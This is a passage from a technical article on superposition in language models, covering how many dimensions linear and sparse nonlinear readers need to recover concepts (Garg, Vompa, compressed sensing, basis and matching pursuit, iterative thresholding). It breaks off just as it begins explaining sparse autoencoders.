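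The team then examined open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token as a concept and took its vector from the output matrix, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. The team modeled prediction error as a constant, for the unpredictability of language itself, plus a term proportional to 1/d^α. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy network's value of 1.

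The agreement is suggestive, but neither measurement is a strong test. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so finding this in a language model is weak evidence about what training did. More than 50,000 token vectors also have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, and measuring that overlap doesn't show how many concepts the middle layers hold, which is the more interesting question. The fitted exponent is less likely to be a coincidence, but wider models usually have more layers too, and the team acknowledges that some of the improvement must come from the extra processing. An earlier theory also predicts errors proportional to 1/d, because wider networks average out more noise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits do not identify the mechanism, and suggest testing whether changes in interference predict changes in error.

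The toy networks show that ordinary training can find overlapping arrangements without anyone designing them, and that sparsity and ReLU are enough to make overlap worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over to large models, but they are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they say may be "too elegant to be true". Concepts in real text are correlated and differ in frequency and importance, and all three properties distort the shapes even in toy networks.

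The arrangement also depends on the training goal. A toy network has to reproduce every magnitude, while a language model has to predict the next token and can ignore magnitudes that don't help. Even a small change to the goal can stop a network from sharing neurons among inputs. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. When trained on squared errors, the network handled only half the inputs. When trained on the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 inputs.

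A neuron can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, so such neurons don't prove that a model has run out of dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite work in which this happened because the random starting weights favored the same neuron for several concepts. Researchers can check for this in a toy network by comparing the true concepts with their vectors, but in a language model they first have to work out what the concepts are.

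## How many concepts a linear reader can recover

When concepts outnumber dimensions, no set of probe vectors reads every magnitude exactly. But a small error is often good enough, so we can choose an error we are willing to accept and ask how many dimensions a network needs to stay within it. Garg and colleagues define linear accessibility in this way. Concepts are linearly accessible with tolerance ε if every concept i has a probe vector b_i such that

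|b_i · x − z_i| < ε

for every text in some chosen set. Their theorems use the set of all texts with at most k active concepts, with magnitudes between −1 and 1. A tolerance above 1 is useless, because a reader that always returns 0 would meet it. A tolerance of 0.5 is just small enough to tell a concept at magnitude 1 from an absent one.

Linear representation does not guarantee any useful tolerance. The three color vectors from earlier, 120 degrees apart in a plane, fit x = Az exactly. By symmetry, the best probe vector for each color points along its representation vector, and the best length is 2/3. If only red is active, at magnitude 1, the readings for red, green and blue are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so the largest error is 1/3. If red and green are both at 1, the readings are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), and the largest error is 2/3. If all three are at 1, x is zero and every linear reader returns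 0 for all three. So this dictionary is accessible with a tolerance just above 1/3 when k = 1 and just above 2/3 when k = 2, but with no useful tolerance when k = 3.

### Enough dimensions for every sparse text

Garg and colleagues prove that C k² log m dimensions are enough, where the constant C depends on the tolerance.

The proof gives every concept a representation vector of length 1 that is also its probe vector. The error in a reading is then the interference from at most k other concepts. No magnitude exceeds 1, so if every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the error is smaller than ε.

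It remains to find m directions whose overlaps are all below μ = ε/k. The coin-toss vectors from the section on interference will do. The probability that at least one pair of them overlaps by more than μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). To keep this probability below δ, we need

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

For a million concepts with 20 active at once and a tolerance of 0.5, every overlap must be below 0.025. Randomly drawn directions meet this limit with 99% probability if d is about 3,200 × (27.6 + 4.6), or 103,000. Doubling the number of concepts in the dictionary adds only about 4,400 dimensions, but doubling the number active at once quadruples the required d.

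Random directions need this many dimensions, but a standard construction from coding theory needs only a tenth as many. Each concept's vector has 10,201 entries, divided into 101 blocks of 101. Each concept also has its own quadratic, such as 3t² + 5t + 7, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 100. In block t, the vector has 1/√101 at the position given by the quadratic's remainder after division by 101, and zeros everywhere else. Because 101 is prime, two different quadratics have the same remainder in at most two blocks, so no two vectors overlap by more than 2/101, or about 0.02. There are 101³ of these quadratics, slightly more than a million, and 20 active concepts cause an error of at most 0.4.

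### Why the requirement grows with the square of k

Garg and colleagues also prove that every linear reader requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, whatever representation and probe vectors we choose. This lower bound nearly matches the first result.

A concept's probe vector can differ from its representation vector, so showing that crowded representation vectors must include similar pairs would not be enough. The proof instead uses the matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is b_i · a_j, the amount that concept j at magnitude 1 adds to the reading of concept i. Its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, and its rank is at most d. The proof must show that if d is too small, some row has at least 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of these have the same sign. A text in which exactly those k concepts are active at magnitude 1 then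 gives concept i a reading larger than ε in size, even though concept i is absent.

To find such a row, Garg and colleagues start from a lemma about matrices that are close to the identity. Noga Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, begins with a well-known fact: a matrix has full rank if each diagonal entry is larger than all the other entries in its row combined, ignoring signs. With 1s on the diagonal and other entries below 0.025, this covers matrices with up to 41 rows. In larger matrices, the small entries can add up to more than 1 and the rank can fall, but only so far. The lemma that Garg and colleagues use states that if an n-by-n matrix has 1s on its diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than μ, its rank is at least a constant times

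ln n / (μ² ln(1/μ)),

provided that μ is between 1/√n and 1/2. So if d is below this value, at least one off-diagonal entry must be larger than μ.

The proof needs 2k large entries in the same row, not just one, so Garg and colleagues apply the lemma to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) concepts. For a million concepts and k = 20, r is about 12,300. Each group's part of BᵀA also has rank at most d, so if d is too small, every group of 12,300 concepts contains a pair in which one concept changes the other's reading by more than 0.025, up or down.

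Each concept can be drawn as a point, with a line joining every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines for which every group of r points includes a connected pair. The arrangement with the fewest lines splits the points into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and connects every pair within a cluster, because any r points must then include two from the same cluster. Here each cluster has about 81 concepts, so each concept has lines to 80 others, and the minimum is 40 million lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in BᵀA. Its million rows therefore average at least 40 large entries each, which is the 2k that the proof requires.

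Because of the condition on μ, the theorem applies only when the tolerance is above √5 × k^1.5/√m, where k is the number of active concepts out of m in total. With a million concepts in total, this limit is 0.2 for 20 active concepts. For 100 active concepts it is 2.2, so the theorem does not cover any useful tolerance in that case.

Garg and colleagues leave the constant in their lower bound unspecified, so the theorem shows how the required number of dimensions grows but not how large it is. A cruder argument, similar to the proof of the Welch bound, gives actual numbers. In any square matrix, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal's sum divided by the rank. With a tolerance of 0.5, the diagonal entries of BᵀA are at least 0.5, so the squared entries add up to at least (m/2)²/d, which is m/(4d) per row on average. But all but a few entries in each row must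 be smaller than 0.5/k in magnitude, so each row's squared entries add up to at most about m/(4k²) + 3. Together, these bounds imply that a million concepts need at least about 400 dimensions when 20 are active and about 9,000 when 100 are.

### Storing in one direction and reading in another

In an earlier example, the c_i were orthogonal, and the representation vectors c_i + 3p and probe vectors c_i + 3q gave exact readings even though each concept's two vectors were almost orthogonal. Garg and colleagues show that the same construction works when the c_i are only nearly orthogonal, which allows more concepts than dimensions. Replacing the 3s with 10s raises the cosine similarity between any two representation vectors, or any two probe vectors, from about 0.9 to 0.99, and lowers the similarity between a concept's own two vectors from about 0.1 to 0.01.

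Interference depends on the overlap between one concept's probe vector and the other concepts' representation vectors, so very similar representation vectors don't necessarily mean that linear reading will fail.

The trick requires long vectors. With the 3s, each vector has length √10, or about 3.2, and with the 10s, each has length about 10. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, and here the dot product must be at least 1 − ε and each length is at most γ. If γ is 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.1, the similarity is at least 0.9, so the two vectors are at most 26 degrees apart.

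Short vectors also keep different concepts' representation vectors apart. With the same γ and tolerance, every other concept's representation vector must be at least 82 degrees from b_i to avoid interfering too much. Since a_i is within 26 degrees of b_i, any two representation vectors are at least 56 degrees apart. At a tolerance of 0.5, a_i and b_i can be 60 degrees apart, and the argument no longer guarantees a minimum angle between different concepts' representation vectors.

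Training favors keeping these vectors short to some extent, since long probe vectors amplify noise and weight decay penalizes large weights. But neither effect sets a fixed limit, so researchers have to measure how far apart the two vectors are in a given model.

### Adding a bias and ReLU

A real neuron adds a bias to its dot product and applies an activation function, which can remove many false readings, as earlier sections showed. Garg and colleagues prove that the bias and activation function do not change the order of the lower bound, even for the easier task of detecting whether a concept is present.

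Suppose each concept is either absent or active at magnitude 1, and we want one neuron per concept whose output is positive exactly when that concept is present. The neuron for concept i computes ReLU(b_i · x + β_i), which is positive exactly when b_i · x is greater than −β_i. So it can detect the concept only if some threshold on b_i · x separates the inputs where the concept is present from those where it is absent. The same is true of any activation function that never decreases as its input grows.

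We can scale b_i so that b_i · a_i = 1. The neuron's threshold must then be below 1, because otherwise the neuron would not fire when concept i is active alone. If there are too few dimensions, Alon's lemma and Turán's theorem imply that some concept i has k other concepts that each add more than 1/k to its reading. When those k concepts are active and concept i is absent, the reading is still above 1, so the neuron fires incorrectly.

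This is compatible with the earlier results because those were about average error. ReLU removes the small false readings that make up most of the error on typical texts, but it can't remove a false reading that is larger than a true one. The theorem also covers only readers with a single neuron per concept. Garg and colleagues leave open the case of two or more layers. A reader that searches for the sparsest explanation of x needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.

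### A typical text instead of the worst one

These guarantees have to hold even for the least favorable 20 concepts out of a million. Vompa asks how many dimensions are enough for a typical text. The setting has four assumptions:

- The representation vectors have length 1, and their directions are independent and uniformly random.
- Each representation vector is also its concept's probe vector.
- The set of at most k active concepts is chosen without regard to the directions.
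- The magnitudes lie between −1 and 1 and are independent of the directions, though they may depend on each other.

Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true magnitudes with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions required is of order k log m instead of k² log m because overlaps with random signs partly cancel. The interference then has a typical size of √(k/d), and keeping it below ε takes k/ε² dimensions. If the overlaps all had the same sign, its typical size would be k/√d, and keeping it below ε would take k²/ε² dimensions.

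The logarithm appears because all m readings have to be accurate at once. Vompa shows that the interference in a single reading exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). The probability that any of the m readings fails is at most m times this, and setting that bound equal to δ and solving for d gives the formula. For a million concepts with 20 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, d is 160 × 19.1, or about 3,100. The interference then has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the tolerance is about six standard deviations. The margin has to be this large because even very rare errors would otherwise show up somewhere among a million readings.

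Noise increases the number of dimensions needed. If we reserve half of the tolerance for it, interference has to stay below 0.25 instead of 0.5, which takes about 12,200 dimensions.

Vompa also simulated the noiseless case, with 64 to 512 dimensions, up to 4,096 concepts, and 40,000 trials per setting. When failures were rare, their frequency was close to what a normal distribution predicts. The simulation confirms the calculation for random directions, but it is not evidence that language models use them.

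The 1% failure probability applies to one text and a random draw of the directions, whereas a trained network has a single set of directions and processes many texts. Averaged over possible draws, at most 1% of texts have a reading that is off by more than 0.5, but a particular draw can do worse. Every draw in 3,100 dimensions also has some combinations of active concepts that cause large errors. If we pick an absent concept and activate the 20 concepts whose directions are closest to its own, its reading will be about 1.6, higher than the reading of a typical concept that is present.

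### Dimensions needed for a million concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare linear and nonlinear readers when 100 concepts out of a million are active. They put the requirement at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. They note that a typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

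Both figures are values of formulas without their constants, k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), so they show how the requirements grow but not how many dimensions a network needs. For 20 active concepts, for example, k² ln m is about 5,500, but the random construction behind that formula needs 103,000 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.5. The figure of 20,000 also comes from a lower bound by Garg and colleagues whose condition on the tolerance fails when 100 concepts are active.

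The table compares these figures with the other estimates. All are for a million concepts, and the first four rows use a tolerance of 0.5. Both rows for random directions allow a 1% chance of failure.

| Estimate | 20 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a typical text, random directions | 3,100 | 15,300 |
| Enough for every text, random directions | 103,000 | 2.6 million |
| Enough for every text, directions from quadratics | 10,201 | 160,801 |
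| Minimum for every text, any directions (crude argument) | 400 | 9,000 |
| Linear lower bound without its constant | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| Nonlinear requirement without its constant | 220 | 920 |

Covering every text takes 103,000 dimensions, about 34 times the 3,100 needed for a typical text, but much of this gap comes from using random directions in both cases. With the quadratics, the ratio is only about three. For 100 active concepts, random directions need more dimensions than there are concepts, so giving each concept its own dimension would be better.

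The crude argument supports the linear half of the comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. With 100 active concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, a linear reader needs at least 9,000 dimensions to handle every text, so 4,096 are too few. On a typical text with random directions, a 4,096-dimensional model would have about 1,400 of a million readings off by more than 0.5, which may be tolerable for some purposes. If only 26 concepts are active, Vompa's formula guarantees that all million readings are within the tolerance on 99% of draws.

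### When concepts are correlated

Some concepts often occur together in real text. Vompa's guarantee can still hold for them, because it covers any set of active concepts. The guarantee fails if training gives these concepts similar directions, because the active set then depends on the directions. Vompa acknowledges that real models may not have the uniform directions its theorem assumes.

Overlaps between concepts can add up to large errors. Suppose 20 concepts are active at magnitude 1 and every pair has an overlap of 0.1. If each representation vector is its own probe vector, the reading for each concept is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, an error of 1.9. The formula for random directions predicts errors of only around 0.08 in 3,100 dimensions. Adding dimensions does not help unless it also reduces the overlaps.

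The guarantee for every sparse text has the opposite problem, since it also covers combinations of concepts that never occur. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear reader can be exact on any number of correlated concepts if their magnitudes vary in no more than d independent ways. In the simplest case, two concepts always have the same magnitude and share one dimension, where each has 0.71 as both its representation vector and its probe vector. Each concept then contributes half of its magnitude to both readings. When both have magnitude 1, both readings are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one appeared alone at magnitude 1, both readings would be 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

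Neither theorem therefore describes a network with correlated concepts well. The definition of linear accessibility allows any set of texts, and the most relevant set contains the concept combinations that occur in the network's inputs. Researchers have to measure these combinations and the network's own directions to find out how accurate linear readings are on that set. If a probe also has to work on unusual texts, the set has to include unfamiliar combinations, which brings the problem closer to the worst case.

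Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data, where they knew the true magnitudes, to train probes to detect whether one concept's magnitude was above 0.5. They withheld some combinations of active concepts from the training data and tested the probes on those. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time. A nonlinear method that had the true dictionary reached about 97%. Some of the linear probe's errors may come from correlations in its training data, as with the singular and plural subjects in GPT-2, rather than from a limit on linear readers.

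Language models also provide indirect evidence that particular combinations of concepts cause trouble. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took the model's activation vectors for the two simpler questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, subtracted the average vector for similar prompts from each, and measured how closely the results aligned. They kept only cases in which the model could answer both simpler questions.

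Llama-3.2-3B answered the combined question correctly less often when the two vectors were more closely aligned. Across groups of questions sorted by alignment, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was −0.855. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. Lu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference, but each of their vectors represents a whole question and probably contains many concepts. Two questions with similar vectors may also be hard to combine for some other reason. If interference is the cause, the errors are concentrated in predictable combinations, and a low average failure rate could hide them.

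## Nonlinear readers that assume few concepts are active

A nonlinear reader, unlike a dot product, can use the fact that only a few concepts are active. It searches for a short list of concepts and magnitudes that would produce the activation vector. If the dictionary is known and only one short list fits, that list gives the exact magnitudes, with no interference.

These methods come from signal processing. A scanner takes d measurements of an image described by m unknown numbers, most of which are zero. The measurements correspond to x and the unknown numbers to z. *Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) showed that d can be far smaller than m if a nonlinear procedure reconstructs the image, and the field is named after the paper.

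### When only one sparse answer fits

If every set of 2k representation vectors is linearly independent, at most one list of magnitudes with k or fewer active concepts can give a particular activation vector. Suppose two different lists gave the same one. Subtracting one list from the other would leave weights on at most 2k concepts, and the weighted sum of their representation vectors would be zero, which contradicts linear independence. The condition is also necessary. Candes and Tao (2004) point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that if a few vectors have a weighted sum of zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two sparse lists for the same vector.

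Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, call the smallest number of linearly dependent vectors in a dictionary its *spark*. An answer with k active concepts is unique if k is less than half the spark. The three color vectors have a spark of 3, so uniqueness holds only when one color is active. Random directions in d dimensions have a spark of d + 1, the highest possible value. In 4,096 dimensions, an answer with up to 2,048 active concepts is therefore unique, however many concepts the dictionary contains.

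A unique answer can still be hard to find. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 concepts from a million, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. When vectors are independent but nearly dependent, two very different lists of magnitudes can give almost the same activation vector, and noise then makes it hard to tell which list is correct.

Candes and Tao introduced a stronger condition that rules this out, the *restricted isometry property*. A dictionary has it for s concepts if there is a δ below 1 such that

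(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Az|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries, where |z|² is the sum of the squared magnitudes. The dictionary then roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. For any two of the color vectors, the smallest possible δ is 0.5. For all three it is 1, because equal magnitudes add up to zero.

If the property holds for 2k concepts, the activation vectors of two k-sparse lists are at least √(1 − δ) times as far apart as the lists themselves. If x includes noise of length η and we find a k-sparse list whose vector lies within η of x, that vector is within 2η of the noiseless one. The list is therefore within 2η/√(1 − δ) of the true magnitudes. For δ = 0.41, this bound is 2.6 times the length of the noise.

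### How many dimensions are enough

Random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). The probability that a particular group of 2k random vectors violates the inequality falls exponentially as d grows. There are roughly (m/k)²ᵏ such groups, so d has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number, 2k log(m/k), to make a violation in any group unlikely. Garg and colleagues contrast this result with the requirement for linear readers, which grows almost as fast as k².

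The guarantee covers every k-sparse text, but the proofs establish it only for values of k much smaller than those that work in experiments. For a dictionary with half as many dimensions as concepts, Candes and Tao proved that their method works when up to 0.023% of the concepts are active. In their experiments, it worked with up to about 17% active.

A sharper result describes a typical text rather than every text. Bruckstein and colleagues report that with random directions, no noise and m much larger than d, recovery almost always succeeds if

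d > 2k ln(m/d)

and almost always fails if d is noticeably smaller. For a million concepts, this gives about 320 dimensions when 20 are active and 1,300 when 100 are. A linear reader with a tolerance of 0.5 needed 3,100 and 15,300 dimensions for a typical text, about ten times as many, and its readings were only approximate. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows about 370 active concepts, compared with 26 for the linear reader.

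Some irrelevant concepts may have magnitudes that are not exactly zero. In a companion paper, *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (2004), Candes and Tao showed that a few random measurements are still enough to recover the magnitudes accurately if, sorted from largest to smallest, they fall off as a power law.

### Basis pursuit

The following dictionary has five concepts in four dimensions. The first four have the representation vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the fifth has (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which also has length 1. Any four of the five vectors are linearly independent, so an activation vector can be written as a combination of two active concepts in at most one way.

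Suppose the first two concepts have magnitude 2 and the rest are absent. Then x = (2, 2, 0, 0), and the dot products with the five representation vectors are (2, 2, 0, 0, 2.4). The fifth concept has the highest reading even though it is absent.

Every list of magnitudes that reproduces x has the form

(2 − 0.7t, 2 − 0.5t, −0.5t, −0.1t, t)

for some number t. *Basis pursuit* chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute magnitudes. At t = 0 the sum is 4. Raising t slightly changes it to 4 + 0.4t, and lowering t raises it faster, so basis pursuit returns (2, 2, 0, 0, 0), which is correct.

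Minimizing the sum of squares instead would give t = 1.2 and the magnitudes (1.16, 1.4, −0.6, −0.12, 1.2), with all five concepts active. Small magnitudes add very little to a sum of squares, so minimizing it favors spreading the activity over many concepts. With absolute values, a magnitude of 0.1 adds a tenth as much as a magnitude of 1, so spreading the activity does not by itself reduce the sum. The problem also becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

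The sparsest list does not always have the smallest sum. If the fifth representation vector were (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the sum would be 4 − 0.2t for small positive t, so basis pursuit would move away from the correct answer and return (0, 0, −0.29, −0.29, 2.86), which has three active concepts instead of two. The condition for basis pursuit to succeed is therefore stricter than the condition for a unique answer. Vompa cites a later result that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse list if the restricted isometry property holds for 2k concepts with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2006) extended the method to noisy vectors.

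### Matching pursuit

*Matching pursuit* builds its list one concept at a time:

1. Take the dot product of x with every representation vector and select the concept with the largest result, ignoring its sign.
2. Find the magnitudes for the selected concepts that come closest to reproducing x.
3. Subtract their weighted sum from x.
4. Repeat with what is left, until almost nothing remains.

This is the "orthogonal" version. The plain version skips the refitting in step 2 and subtracts only the newest match. Both versions make about k passes through the dictionary instead of searching all combinations.

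In the five-concept example, matching pursuit fails on (2, 2, 0, 0) because the absent fifth concept has the largest dot product. If the first two concepts have magnitudes 4 and 1 instead, x = (4, 1, 0, 0) and the dot products are (4, 1, 0, 0, 3.3). Matching pursuit selects the first concept and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). The second concept then has a dot product of 1 and the fifth only 0.5, so the next selection is also correct.

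A reader that finds concepts one at a time works better when their magnitudes decline steeply, because the strongest concept stands out and subtracting it removes most of the interference with the next one. When several concepts have similar magnitudes, an absent concept that overlaps with all of them can score higher than any of them. Basis pursuit is less sensitive to this because, without noise, whether it succeeds depends on which concepts are active and on the signs of their magnitudes, not on their sizes.

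If all overlaps are small enough, matching pursuit works whatever the magnitudes are. Suppose every overlap is at most μ and the strongest of k active concepts has magnitude z. That concept's reading is at least z(1 − (k − 1)μ), while an absent concept's reading is at most zkμ. The first selection is correct if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The subtraction leaves a weighted sum of the same k representation vectors, so the argument also applies to every later selection. Tropp's *Greed is Good* showed that one condition can guarantee that both matching pursuit and basis pursuit work, and this limit on k is enough for both to succeed.

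The previous section used a dictionary whose overlaps were all below 0.025. With 20 concepts active at magnitude 1, dot products could be off by almost 0.5. But 20 is below the limit of 20.5, so either pursuit method recovers the magnitudes exactly from the same vectors.

This guarantee also understates how many active concepts the methods can recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both methods on 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The largest overlap was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active concept, but both methods reliably recovered up to 26. Matching pursuit did somewhat better than basis pursuit when the magnitudes followed a normal distribution, which mixes large and small values. This advantage disappeared when every active magnitude was 1 or −1. With noise a tenth as long as the vector, both methods worked well up to about 15 active concepts.

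### Iterative thresholding

*Iterative thresholding* updates all the magnitudes at once. Starting from zero, it repeats the step

new z = shrink(z + Aᵀ(x − Az)/L).

The term x − Az is the part of the activation vector left over after subtracting the reconstruction from the current magnitudes, and multiplying by Aᵀ gives the dot product of this remainder with every representation vector. L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and dividing by it keeps the updates from overshooting. The shrink function sets magnitudes smaller than a fixed threshold to zero and moves the rest toward zero by that threshold.

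For the five-concept dictionary, L is 2. With x = (2, 2, 0, 0) and a threshold of 0.1, the first round gives magnitudes of (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 1.1), and the absent fifth concept is still the strongest. But these magnitudes predict 0.55 for the third entry of x, which is actually 0. Later rounds correct this, and the magnitudes settle at (1.69, 1.72, 0, 0, 0.15). The remaining errors come from the shrinking, which lowers the true magnitudes and leaves a small false one. A smaller threshold reduces these errors but takes more rounds.

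The method needs only multiplications by A and its transpose, so it suits very large dictionaries. A variant called iterative hard thresholding keeps the k largest magnitudes in each round and sets the rest to zero, without shrinking the ones it keeps.

Vompa compared matching pursuit with iterative hard thresholding by using each as the reader in a sparse autoencoder that used 32 concepts per input. Vompa then replaced activation vectors in the language model Qwen3-4B and in CLIP with the rebuilt ones and measured how much each model's error rose. In Qwen3-4B, the error rose by 0.04 with matching pursuit, 0.10 to 0.13 with hard thresholding, and 0.10 with a single pass that keeps the largest readings. In CLIP, matching pursuit (0.020) was only slightly better than hard thresholding (0.023 to 0.029), and both were much better than the single pass (0.056).

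Vompa attributes the difference to the magnitudes, which fall off steeply in the language model but more gradually in CLIP. This agrees with the theory of matching pursuit. But each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so some of the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the reading methods.

### The sparsest answer can be wrong

The three color vectors show how much these methods depend on their assumptions. With red and green at magnitude 2 and blue absent, every list of magnitudes that reproduces the activation vector (1, 1.73) has the form (2 + t, 2 + t, t). Setting t = −2 gives (0, 0, −2), which uses one color instead of two.

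The sparsest answer is therefore blue at −2, which is wrong. Basis pursuit returns it because its absolute values sum to 2, compared with 4 for the correct answer. Matching pursuit also returns it, because the dot product with blue is −2, which is larger in size than the other two dot products, both 1. Subtracting −2 times the blue vector leaves a remainder of zero, so the method stops.

If magnitudes can't be negative, t must be at least 0. The list at t = 0 is then both the sparsest and the one with the smallest sum, so basis pursuit returns (2, 2, 0). A matching pursuit that considers only positive dot products also finds the correct magnitudes, selecting red and green in turn.

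The new assumption helps only if it is true. If a negative magnitude stands for the opposite of a concept, a text could have blue at −2. A reader that excludes negative magnitudes would instead report red and green, which are both absent. Both combinations produce the same activation vector, so evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the model computes its magnitudes.

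### Why a flat boundary bends

Suppose we only want to know whether red is above 0.5. In concept space, where each color has its own axis, the boundary is the plane where red equals 0.5. If magnitudes can't be negative and at most two colors are active, the possible texts lie on three flat faces, one for each pair of colors. Projecting to two dimensions lays these faces side by side, and each fills a third of the resulting plane.

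The boundary crosses two of the faces, starting at (0.5, 0) on both. It runs in the direction of the green vector on the red–green face and the blue vector on the red–blue face. These directions are 120 degrees apart, so the flat boundary has become a line with a sharp bend.

No straight boundary can replace the nonlinear reader. One text might have red at 0.6 and green at 1, and another red at 0.6 and blue at 1. Their activation vectors are (0.1, 0.87) and (0.1, −0.87), which average to (0.1, 0), the vector for a third text with only red, at 0.1. Any straight boundary that puts the first two texts on the "high red" side also puts the third there.

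A probe can still look perfect if its training texts don't include every pair of concepts. Suppose they contain red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue. The probe vector (1, 0.58) has a dot product of 1 with red, 0 with green and −1 with blue, so its reading is red minus blue. On red–green texts, the reading equals red's magnitude. On green–blue texts, it is never positive, which correctly indicates that red is not high.

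On a new text with red and blue both at 1, the probe's reading is 0, so it misses red. If both magnitudes are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe is right on only 62.5% of red–blue texts and misses three-quarters of those where red is high. A sparse reader that excludes negative magnitudes avoids these errors, because only one set of magnitudes with at most two colors active can produce each vector. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the same kind of example, with three concepts in two dimensions and one pair withheld, to argue for sparse recovery over linear probes.

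When a space has at least as many dimensions as concepts and the representation vectors are independent, a flat boundary stays flat. A probe can still fail on new combinations if its training data led it to rely on the wrong concept, but a better linear probe exists. In the color example, no linear probe works for all three pairs. The problem should be milder in a language model's activation space, because typical overlaps of around 0.016 bend a boundary much less than overlaps of 0.5. A new combination would cause a large error only if it contained many interfering concepts or a few very strong ones.

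### Can a network read its own activations this way?

One layer of neurons can carry out only the first round of iterative thresholding. Starting from z = 0, that round takes the dot products of x with the representation vectors, divides by L and subtracts a threshold. If magnitudes can't be negative, the shrink function is ReLU with a negative bias. The result is a linear reader with a threshold. Garg and colleagues showed that such a reader needs nearly as many dimensions as a plain linear reader.

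Several layers could do more rounds, with each layer comparing the current estimates with the activation vector and passing improved estimates to the next. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer can do this for a particular task. The prompt contains example lists of numbers, each followed by a weighted sum of its entries. All the sums use the same hidden weights, most of which are zero, and the model has to predict the sum for a new list. The hidden weights correspond to the magnitudes z, the sums make up x, and the example lists are the rows of A.

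In this construction, each attention layer computes the update and the following MLP block applies the threshold. The error shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, whereas in ordinary iterative thresholding it falls only about as fast as one over the number of rounds. The construction converges faster because each layer has its own weight matrix, which adjusts the update to the statistics of the example lists.

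Liu and colleagues also trained two 12-layer transformers on prompts that each had ten example lists of 20 numbers, with three nonzero hidden weights. Both predicted the new sums more accurately than 12 rounds of ordinary iterative thresholding. They also worked when every prompt had different example lists, where earlier trained versions of the algorithm, built for one fixed dictionary, failed. Both transformers became much more accurate when the nonzero weights were always among the first ten, so they had learned to use this pattern in the training data.

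The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that training can produce a good solver. Neither establishes that the trained transformers use iterative thresholding, because the experiments compared only prediction errors, not the steps inside the networks.

The task also differs from reading concepts in a language model because the prompt supplies the dictionary, which a language model would have to store in its weights. Storing the estimates is harder. In the construction, the vector at each position has 42 entries, enough for a separate estimate of all 20 hidden weights. A language model's 4,096 dimensions would be too few for separate estimates of a million magnitudes. The model could estimate the magnitudes of only the concepts it needs for the next computation, or store the estimates in superposition too, where they would interfere with each other.

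Vompa argues that extra layers could let language models use concepts packed too densely for a linear reader, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much they do this. If they do, a failed linear probe would not prove that a model lacks a concept or ignores it. Researchers could look for iterative decoding by tracking a false reading through successive layers. If the model decodes this way, the reading should shrink as the model corrects for the concepts that caused it, and blocking those corrections should change the model's output.

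## Magnitudes from dictionaries that must be learned

The methods so far start from a known dictionary. For a real model, researchers have only the activation vectors, often hundreds of millions of them, and must work out the representation vectors and the magnitudes together. They usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns both as it is trained to reconstruct the activation vectors. Any error in the dictionary causes errors in the magnitudes, and researchers have no true magnitudes to check against.

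### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has m internal units, called *latents* to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not match. It processes each activation vector x in three steps:

1. The *encoder* subtracts a learned constant vector c from x and takes the dot product of the result with a learned probe vector b_i for each latent.
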